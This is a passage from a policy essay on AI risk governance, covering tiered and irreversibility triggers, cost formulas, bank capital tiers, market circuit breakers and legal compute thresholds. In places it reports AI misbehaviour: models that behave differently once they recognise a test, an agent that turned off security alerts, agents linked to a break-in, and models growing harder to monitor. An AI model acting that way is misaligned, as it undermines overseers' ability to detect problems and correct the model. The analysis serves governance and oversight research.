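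The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally thought several groups should set thresholds together. For a hospital trigger, the outside expert might be a radiologist from another region who knows how long recruitment takes.

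Auditors cost money, and the hospital would have to spend time answering their questions. A regulator could reduce both by auditing only a random sample of hospitals each year, plus any that claim an unusually short lead time.

### Growth in jumps

The formula assumes that the share keeps doubling at the same pace, which can't last, since a share can't pass 100%. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as fewer people are left to adopt them. If the insurer's AI spreads this way, the formula sets the triggers too low. With the same early doubling times, the safe triggers would be about 74% and 33%, rather than the formula's 57% and 10%.

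That is a large drawback of caution, especially in the fast case. But the insurer can't be sure early on that growth will slow, and it would like to believe it will. A reasonable compromise is to start with the simple formula and update the doubling time as new figures come in. If growth slows, the measured doubling time gets longer and the trigger rises automatically.

Sudden jumps are more dangerous. Suppose the slow-growing insurer is at 50%, below its trigger of 57%, and then moves its whole motor insurance department to the AI in one weekend, raising the share to 75%. At the old rate of growth, it would reach 80% in about five weeks, but a reversal takes six months.

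The insurer can handle a planned jump by applying the trigger to the share that the jump would produce. It would then have seen on Friday that 75% was too high, and moved only part of the department. This would slow some safe expansions, because someone has to do the calculation before each one.

Unplanned jumps are harder to handle. A merger might lead half of the experienced staff to resign, or the only rival supplier might go out of business, which would lengthen the lead time. The formula can't predict such events, so the insurer can only allow for them in its margin or recalculate the trigger when one happens.

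### Departures from a default

Some deployers will have good reasons to use different values from everybody else. A regulator that forbids all departures is left with the uniform limit that local differences made unsuitable, but if it allows any departure a manager finds convenient, it has no limit.

The FAA's rule for braking on wet runways is partly fixed in advance and partly dependent on context. Anti-skid systems differ in how well they work, so the FAA gives each type a default efficiency of 30% for the simplest, 50% for a better type and 80% for the best. A manufacturer can use a higher figure for its own system if it establishes that figure by flight tests on a smooth, wet runway. Manufacturers that don't want to pay for the analysis can use the default.

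Waghmare and Sufi apply a similar principle to AI agents. Their system normally puts any action it doesn't recognise in R4, the strictest class. A company can lower the class for its own setting, but only if it documents the reason. For a file edit, for example, it has to state what it will save before the edit, how it will restore it and how long it will keep the copy. If the system can't confirm before the edit that the copy exists, the stricter class applies again. This check is useful because it makes the exception depend on the copy that justifies it, much as the hospital's lower trigger depends on its neighbours' signed agreement.

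They allow no such exception when an agent discloses information to outsiders. Publishing a model's weights belongs in the same group.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a written record doesn't make a reason true. Staff who have to justify departures every week may also start copying last week's justification. It would help to let anyone adopt a stricter value without asking and to require written reasons only for looser ones. It would also help to have someone outside the organisation read a few of those reasons each year.

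The insurer should have to record a departure from the default well before its share nears the trigger, while it can still discuss calmly whether its lead time is really four months. If most insurers ask for the same departure and have good evidence for it, the default is probably wrong and the regulator should change it for all of them.

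## Tiered triggers

The insurer's formula has only one trigger, and the only action it triggers is a full reversal. Reversing a deployment is expensive, so an insurer with no other option will want strong evidence before it acts, and by then the deployment may be close to irreversible. Tiered triggers let the insurer take cheaper steps first, such as checking the AI's work more often or keeping the AI out of new departments.

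### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose an organisation faces a loss *H* with probability *p*, and an action that costs *C* would prevent it. The organisation pays *C* whether or not the loss was ever coming. If it does nothing, it loses *p* × *H* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *H*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/*H*

Say the insurer would lose 1,000 if its AI failed after nobody could take over (the numbers are invented, and the units don't matter).

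| Action | Cost | Worth taking if the probability of the loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 0.1% |
| Halt to expansion | 20 | 2% |
| Rollback | 200 | 20% |

With a single trigger, the insurer would choose the wrong response across much of this range. If it could only roll back, and waited until the risk reached 20%, it would do nothing at 10%, accepting an expected loss of 100 that a halt might have prevented for 20. If it rolled back at 0.1%, it would pay 200 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

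Taken literally, though, the table implies that nobody should ever roll back, because closer monitoring prevents the same loss at a cost of 1. The rule works only if *p* is the probability that the loss happens despite the cheaper actions. Suppose the loss has a 25% chance of happening if the insurer does nothing and a 10% chance if it halts expansion. Once it has halted, rolling back would cost 200 to save an expected 100, so it should not roll back.

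Monitoring is also worth paying for only if someone would act on the results. If it would reveal the danger in time and the insurer would then roll back, monitoring saves 1,000 − 200 = 800, and the threshold is 1/800, or 0.125%.

Monitoring can also require significant resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. If closer monitoring cost the insurer 20 instead of 1, the insurer would need as much evidence to justify monitoring as to justify a halt.

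Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly, but mistakes about the cheap actions cost little. If the insurer starts monitoring when the real probability is 0.05%, it spends 1 to save an average of 0.5. If it rolls back when the real probability is 10%, it spends 200 to save an average of 100. So people can write the lower triggers early, using rough guesses, and reserve their most careful work for the rollback trigger.

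### Keeping the rollback workable

The rule assumes that an action still works when someone takes it. Past the point of no return, the insurer would pay 200 for a rollback and suffer the loss anyway. If *s* is the chance that the rollback still works, the rule becomes

*p* > *C*/(*s* × *H*)

When *s* is 50%, the insurer should roll back only if the probability of the loss is above 40%. When *s* is below 20%, a rollback is never worth its cost.

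This can put the insurer in a bad position, because experienced staff may leave while it gathers evidence. Suppose the probability of the loss is 15% today, and in six months the insurer will learn that it is either 30% or zero, with equal chances. If a rollback is still certain to work then, the insurer can use it in the 30% case, paying 200 to avoid an expected loss of 300. That saves 100 half the time, so the option is worth 50 today. If the rollback has only a 50% chance of working by then, it would cost 200 to save an expected 150, so the option is worth nothing.

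The insurer should therefore pay up to 50 now to keep the ability to roll back in six months. A halt to expansion that costs 20 and preserves this ability is worth it, even if it doesn't make the AI any safer.

The lower tiers should protect the higher ones. The mammography hospital has to start recruiting when it is down to eleven readers. It could begin holding regular sessions without the AI at fifteen and start filling every vacancy at thirteen. The sessions would keep the remaining readers in practice, and filling vacancies would slow the fall towards eleven.

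### Tiers for AI models

Most published tiers for AI, including Anthropic's safety levels and the successive limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, apply to models rather than to the places that use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares measures that companies could use to set tiers, but doesn't set any itself. Besides thresholds based on compute, capability and risk, it describes *outcome-based* thresholds, for which a company starts with an outcome it considers intolerable, lists the ways someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model makes any of them possible.

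The Frontier Model Forum thinks compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine. A company that follows this advice has two tiers of triggers, because compute, a crude measure, triggers tests, and the test results trigger safeguards. This fits the cost rule, since weak evidence is enough to justify a cheap test. The Forum leaves open how companies should combine thresholds in general and how to decide whether a model has crossed one.

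Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most developed early warnings. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below these levels it sets *alert thresholds*, meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before Google next assesses it. Google can test more often or adjust the alerts if progress speeds up, so it has at least considered lead time.

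In 2025 Google reported that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues quote Google as saying that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place. This is how a lower tier should work, since Google began preparing before it had to do anything drastic.

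In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less severe risks. One of them applies when Google can't rule out that a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, to seriously undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model. Google recommends much stronger protection for the weights if AI makes AI research substantially faster than its historical rate. It recommends even stronger protection if AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

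Google keeps a lot of discretion, however. If a model passes an alert threshold but Google judges it to be far from the critical level, the response plan may include changing the alert. That is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but Google makes that judgement itself. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it thinks the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It is strange to allow flexibility here, because publication cannot be undone.

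Outside reviewers have criticised Google's governance as well. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, calls the new tracked levels an improvement but calls the governance section thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded an earlier version. It gave that version 50% for how it tracked risk, because Google monitored only capabilities, and 0% on whether it named people who could challenge management's decisions about risk.

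The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company that signs has to define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, outline the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when it will reach the next one. Requiring an unreached tier is a good idea, because it keeps a company from running out of triggers just as its models become most dangerous. But each company sets its own thresholds, and may choose lenient ones.

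Describing a harm is easier than finding a tier that would be reached before it happens. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a person done it. Most people would recognise such an event, but a trigger set there would come too late to prevent it.

Two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, use "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes only basic tests for models below the yellow line and more rigorous checks for models above it. In the two organisations' framework, as described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer near a yellow line adds protection and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release.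 Because restrictions may not follow, this limit is softer than a red line in the strict sense.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested then-recent models in seven areas and published the results, now more than a year old, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, more than in any other area. The warning may have been correct, but a warning that applies to most models doesn't help anyone decide which ones need attention first.

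OpenAI's approach of November 2026 has tiers based on how widely it uses a model. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also review the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, models in research now train without live internet access. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it broader access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code.

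Of these designs, OpenAI's stages follow reversibility most closely, because each stage exposes more people and systems to the model, and OpenAI can withdraw a model more easily before it has customers. But the stages end at release, when customers begin to depend on the model, so an insurer that buys it still needs its own triggers for that dependence.

| Design | Indicator | Tiers | Actions | Decider |
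|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Compute, capability, risk or outcomes | None of its own | Closer inspection, sometimes stronger safeguards | Not specified |
| Google | Capabilities | Alert thresholds, tracked levels and critical levels | Response plan, safeguards and tighter security | "The appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, plus other measures if a company wishes | Each company's own, at least one not yet reached | Safeguards, or restricting or withdrawing the model | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
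| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Mainly tests of capabilities | Yellow line and red line | Extra protection, then possible limits on development or release | The developer |
| OpenAI's stages | Evidence about behaviour and safeguards | Research, internal deployment and external deployment | A safety review before each move | OpenAI, with oversight from a board committee |

### Capital tiers for American banks

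These AI designs are all recent, but American banking has used tiered triggers since the early 1990s. After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for reacting too slowly. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to treat a bank more strictly as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so it shows how large a loss the bank can absorb.

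*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists the five tiers. The table leaves out one of the ratios. Risk-based capital compares capital with assets weighted by risk, while leverage compares it with total unweighted assets.

| Tier | Total risk-based capital | Leverage capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No corrective action |
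| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | No corrective action |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as making the bank dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Regulators generally close the bank within 90 days |

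A bank drops a tier if it fails any one of the ratios. For example, a bank with healthy risk-based capital but only 3.5% leverage capital counts as undercapitalised. Regulators can also move a bank down a tier for unsafe practices, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. A critically undercapitalised bank can stay open past 90 days only if its main regulator and the deposit insurer agree and write down why.

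The financial crisis tested this system severely. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest tiers, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the federal deposit insurance fund money, although the system's main purpose was to prevent such losses. Of the 299 banks that did not fail, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

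GAO thought the main problem was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank usually has trouble with its loans, earnings or management before its capital falls, and by the time it drops into the lower tiers it may be beyond rescue. GAO tested measures of asset quality and liquidity and found that they helped predict failure. They also did better at identifying the 25 banks that failed without entering the lower tiers.

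Speed was another problem. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, which left little time to write a recovery plan and raise money. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that regulators had applied the system properly, but that the sudden downturn and the system's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

Regulators often knew about the trouble earlier. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But regulators didn't have to act at that stage, and in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last few days. By the time they had to act, it was too late to help. GAO recommended that they consider additional early triggers that would require action.

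The figures probably understate how well the system worked. They leave out banks that raised capital to avoid falling into the lower tiers, and regulators told GAO that the system encouraged this. GAO also found that banks that failed after going through the tiers caused losses about as large, relative to their assets, as banks that failed without going through them. But banks in the second group had often run out of cash suddenly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tiers.

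Reform has been slow. A 2010 law required the Federal Reserve to write a rule on earlier intervention. The rule was supposed to take effect in January 2012, but a GAO report written after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 found that the Federal Reserve still hadn't finished it. The bank had counted as well capitalised until shortly before depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

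Hospitals could make the same mistake as the bank regulators. A hospital's count of practised readers includes people who have already decided to leave, so the share of readers close to retirement may give an earlier warning. Whichever early indicator the hospital chooses should trigger a compulsory action, even if that is only to meet and record a decision. Bank regulators do have some advantages that a hospital lacks, including standard accounting definitions of capital, records of thousands of banks, and the power to close a bank that disagrees with them.

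### Stock-market circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* stops share trading when prices fall too far in one day. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, about 12% at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400.

By 1997 the exchanges had raised the limits to 350 and 550 points and shortened the halts, but share prices had risen much faster than the limits. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, by then only about 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow reached the 550-point limit in less than half an hour, and the market closed early. The Dow had lost about 7%, less than a third of the fall in 1987, and regained more than half of the loss the next day.

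In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the fixed point limits with percentage falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. Since 2013 the limits have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in a broader index, the S&P 500. In March 2020, falls of 7% stopped trading on four days, but no fall reached 13%.

The original rule's series of halts could be useful, but the meaning of its unit would change. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better methods let developers build risky systems with less computing power than people expected, so the same number of operations can produce a more capable model over time. For hospitals, a loss of three readers would be a poor common limit, because three readers are a quarter of the staff at one hospital and a tenth at another.

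China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300 index fell 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7% it would stop for the rest of the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% only a few minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday the index hit the 7% limit before 10 a.m., after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four days.

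The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had warned in 1994 that circuit breakers could cause this. Traders who fear being trapped by a halt have a reason to sell first, and their selling makes the halt more likely. China's limits were so close together that when trading resumed after the 5% halt, traders had very little time to sell before the 7% limit.

The circuit breaker doesn't explain the whole fall. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares kept falling after the regulator suspended the system, and lost about a fifth of their value over January. After the American halts in March 2020, prices didn't fall to the next limit, which suggests that wider spacing between limits helps, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

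People who deploy AI could react to an approaching trigger as the traders did. If the mammography hospital must fill every vacancy once it is down to thirteen readers, a manager who wants to save money may hurry three people into early retirement while it still has fourteen. An AI company that expects a rule against publishing powerful models might publish one sooner. A regulator can weaken the first incentive by counting everyone who left in the previous six months when it sets the hospital's tier. It has no similar remedy for published weights, so it would be better to bring a limit on publication into force the day it is announced.

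The comparison with markets is poor in other ways. An exchange measures prices every second and can stop trading immediately, while a hospital may take months to learn that its readers have lost skill. A trading halt also does very little harm, because investors can still trade the shares an hour later, whereas a hospital that stops using a good AI system for a year may miss cancers.

### Spacing the tiers

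To avoid China's problem, a lower trigger has to come early enough for its action to take effect before the next trigger. The insurer can calculate the gap with the same kind of formula as before. If its rollback trigger is *T*, its AI's share of claims doubles every *D* months, and the lower tier's action takes *M* months to work, the lower trigger should be no higher than

*T* × 2^(−*M*/*D*)

Suppose it takes two months to halt expansion. The fast-growing insurer, whose share doubles every four months and whose rollback trigger is 10%, should order the halt at about 7%. The slow-growing insurer, whose share doubles every 12 months and whose rollback trigger is 57%, can wait until about 50%.

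A deployment may still jump past a tier, as some banks did. The insurer should then go straight to the action for the highest tier the deployment has reached. If a merger takes it from 5% to 12% overnight, halting expansion and waiting would waste time the insurer doesn't have.

Being able to act quickly solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop further output from models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, ITHome reports. But OpenAI took nine days to connect July's Hugging Face break-in with its own agents, and it couldn't order a stop to an attack it didn't know about. It would now gain much more from tracing such incidents to its agents sooner than from stopping its models faster.

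### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also behave differently near a trigger because it may notice that someone is testing it, which could lead a company to put it in the wrong tier. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of what people mostly worry about, which is that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is measuring.

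The tests still had some value, because models that did better in them tended to do better in real use too. That is enough to choose the safer of two models. A trigger requires the measured rate itself to be accurate, because it compares that rate with a fixed value. Suppose a company halts a deployment if a model ignores more than 2% of warnings, and the model ignores 3% in tests but 1% in real use. The company would halt unnecessarily. If the two rates were reversed, it would continue when it should have stopped.

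OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehaviour while it trains a model, and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. It monitors real work inside the company as well, where a model is less likely to treat its task as a test. In one case, an agent turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Rare failures may take a long time to appear this way, and some are too dangerous to wait for, so OpenAI also uses other AI agents to provoke them. A company could require the stricter tier whenever tests and real use point to different tiers. This would cause more false alarms, which are acceptable at the lower tiers but perhaps not for a rollback.

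### Top tiers left undefined

Companies tend to describe their lowest tiers in detail and leave the highest ones for later, as Anthropic did with ASL-4. Google says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, because it can't always anticipate what more capable models will need.

Google has a point, since safeguards written in 2023 for the models of 2026 would probably have been bad. But a company usually has the least time to work out what to do at the top tier, and it has the most to lose by stopping there. If it reaches that tier without a plan, the people who write one will be under pressure to approve whatever is ready.

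A default action would solve much of this. If a model reaches the top tier before people have agreed on safeguards, the rule could require the company to keep it at its current stage until they do. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a rule like this for the Critical level. Nobody would have to predict the right safeguards years ahead, and the people who most want to continue would have a reason to finish the safeguard plan early.

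Some deployments can become irreversible even if their use of AI stops expanding, so they need an active default. At the mammography hospital, readers will keep retiring after expansion stops. Its default could be to replace every reader who leaves until the board has approved a recovery plan.

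## Periodic re-review

Conditions at the mammography hospital will change, and so will its AI. The hospital could treat its first triggers as provisional and commit everyone to reviewing them. But people could use a review to get rid of an inconvenient trigger as well as to correct a bad one, so the hospital needs rules about when it may change a trigger and on what evidence.

Compute thresholds show why numbers need reviewing, because several governments have written one into law and training runs have grown quickly since.

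### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission must amend this number "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, but it has no deadline. Once it adopts a change, *Article 97* gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

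A change to the threshold looked likely in mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for companies to contest the presumption. In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it still hadn't committed to a change. National representatives on the EU's AI Board discussed recent technology on 18 November, but the summary in Uuk (2026),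 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no new threshold.

The United States had a federal reporting threshold for AI models for less than 15 months. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and told the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the threshold had much time to become outdated.

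California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions based on these thresholds need updating. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only make recommendations, which the Legislature may ignore. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

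New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules. That power doesn't necessarily include changing a number in the statute.

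| Law | Operations | Provision for revision | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission amends it when necessary, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force, apparently unchanged |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department updates it regularly | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A yearly assessment, with any change left to the Legislature | In force |
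| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Broad rulemaking power for a new state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### How a compute threshold ages

Developers use more computing power every year, so a fixed computing threshold covers more and more models. They also learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, and a regulator still using a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) gives some reasons the computing power needed falls, including *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one.

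These problems call for opposite corrections. A regulator that wants to spare less advanced developers should raise the compute threshold, and one that wants to catch every model as capable as the best of 2023 should lower it. A compute threshold alone can't do both, so a review has to consider what to measure as well as where to set the threshold. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were divided over compute thresholds but widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

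### How many models a fixed threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed a fixed threshold and compares this with the number that would exceed a threshold set relative to the largest model so far.

They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much of the total, so about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the forecast 1,000 times, varying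 their assumptions about growth, the division between sizes, and the largest model's share of the total.

The table shows their median forecasts. The third column comes from subtracting each year's total from the next, which makes it roughly comparable with the last column.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | New models above 10²⁵ | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
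|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 15 |

By 2028, the fixed European threshold would cover about three times as many new models a year as the relative one. The 90% ranges for 2028 are wide: 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵, 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, and 7 to 35 near the largest.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the forecast range. This is limited evidence for the method, because they built it using data from those same years and some of the ranges were very wide. Their dataset also leaves out many less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. But some of the models may never go on sale in Europe, so the Commission may have fewer to deal with.

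A relative threshold would give regulators a steady workload, but it would rise whether or not the danger did. Kumar and Manning note that the largest models have grown four- to fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, the threshold would rise about 90-fold, and a model that needed scrutiny in 2025 could be exempt in 2028 with the same abilities. One company could even take its rivals out of scope by training a much larger model.

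Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. The risk of irreversible harm usually comes from absolute size. Published weights that would help someone make a biological weapon don't become safer because another company has trained a larger model. Hacking may be a partial exception, since defenders can use the newer model to find and fix the flaws that an older one would exploit.

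### How often to review

The insurer's growth formula can also be used to work out how often to review. If a quantity doubles every *D* months, keeping the change between reviews below a factor *f* means reviewing at least every

*t* = *D* × log₂ *f*

months. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a yearly review meets an eightfold change. Keeping the change below 1.5 times requires a review every 4 × 0.585 ≈ 2.3 months.

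| Doubling time | Change between yearly reviews | Interval that keeps the change below 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 2.3 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 4.1 months |
| 12 months | 2 times | 7 months |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 14 months |

The factor of 1.5 is arbitrary, but the choice affects how strict the limit has to be. If the danger can grow eightfold before the next review, a cautious regulator has to set the limit at an eighth of the level it thinks is safe today, compared with two thirds if the danger can grow only 1.5 times. This gives companies a reason to accept frequent reviews, because they get a more generous limit.

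The right doubling time depends on what the threshold is for. The length of an AI system's tasks may matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is little help to the mammography hospital in predicting when its radiologists will retire. The hospital loses a reader every three months, so it would fall from fifteen readers, its first tier, to eleven, its last, in a year. With yearly reviews, it might not notice the decline until it had to start recruiting, so it should count its readers every quarter.

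A legislature may also be too slow to benefit from frequent reviews. Under Article 97, an amendment normally takes effect after three to six months, and at a four-month doubling time the relevant capability grows 1.7 to 2.8 times in that period. With reviews every 2.3 months, the Commission would start the next review before the last had changed anything. The Commission would do better to propose a number suited to the date when the change takes effect. A legislature could also approve a formula once and let officials update the inputs, much as American exchanges did when they replaced points with percentages in their circuit breakers.

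### What frequent reviews cost

Reviewing a threshold every 2.3 months means about five reviews a year. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a proper review of one risk took six people one month (an invented figure), covering the Code of Practice's four main risks would take 120 person-months a year. That would occupy ten people full-time, more than a quarter of the unit, and leave them no time to test models. Anthropic moved its own full assessments from a three-month to a six-month schedule for a similar reason.

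A simple calculation can balance this cost against the cost of an outdated number. Say each review costs *c*, and having the number wrong by one doubling costs *k* a year. If a review corrects the number completely and the error then grows steadily, the average error between reviews is *t*/(2*D*) doublings, so the total yearly cost is

12*c*/*t* + *k* × *t*/(2*D*)

which is lowest when

*t* = √(24*cD*/*k*)

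With a review cost of €25,000, an error cost of €200,000 and a doubling time of four months, the best interval between reviews is about 3.5 months, and the total cost is about €173,000 a year. Reviewing every 2.3 months raises the total only to €187,000, but reviewing once a year raises it to €325,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. Small departures from the best interval add little cost, so there is no need to argue over two months or four. Tripling the doubling time to twelve months would lengthen the best interval only to six months, so slower change justifies fewer reviews, but not proportionally fewer.

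Most reviews can also be short. A hospital employee could check each quarter whether any input has changed enough to matter, and convene the full board only if one has. Some of the information for such checks already exists. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, large developers in California must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the state reviews its definitions only once a year.

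### Events that should prompt a review

With yearly reviews, an important event waits an average of six months for the next review. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months grows almost threefold. A threshold should therefore list the events that require an unscheduled review and include a deadline for holding it.

A new model belongs on the list because it may change both what the AI can do and how much people rely on it. A serious incident does too. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Hugging Face break-in happened days before the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. Uuk reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed.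 It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. A listed event with a 30-day deadline would have required at least a provisional decision on whether the thresholds still made sense.

A failed rollback test may be the most informative event of all. If the slow-growing insurer finds that a reversal takes twelve months instead of six, its trigger falls from 57% to 40% under the lead-time formula. If its share were already 45%, it should have started reversing earlier, even though the AI's behavior had not changed.

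The list can easily get too long. Large AI companies release models so often that reviewing everything each time would leave no time for other work. A short check is enough when a new version is only slightly better than the last.

### Rules for loosening and tightening

Businesses already adjust limits as they learn. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe a bank that ran 100 existing client files through a new lending model and compared the model's recommendations with those of bank staff. After launch, the bank kept reviewing samples and used disagreements to update the model's thresholds. This works well for finding errors, as long as the staff haven't come to rely on the model.

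People are also more likely to notice false alarms than missed cases. At Nasdaq, which runs a stock exchange, investigators report false alarms to the developers, who recalibrate the alerts. But nobody may ever find out about a missed fraud, so developers who respond only to complaints will gradually loosen the limit. Lanzolla and colleagues say that periodic reviews should look at missed cases as well.

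An irreversibility threshold needs stricter rules, because loosening it once at the wrong time may be enough to pass the point of no return. The most useful rule is a ban on loosening the threshold while its trigger is close. The hospital could define "close" as less than a year away at the current rate of loss, so nobody could lower the trigger of eleven once the hospital had fifteen readers or fewer. A signed lending agreement would still lower the trigger, because the original rule already provides for it.

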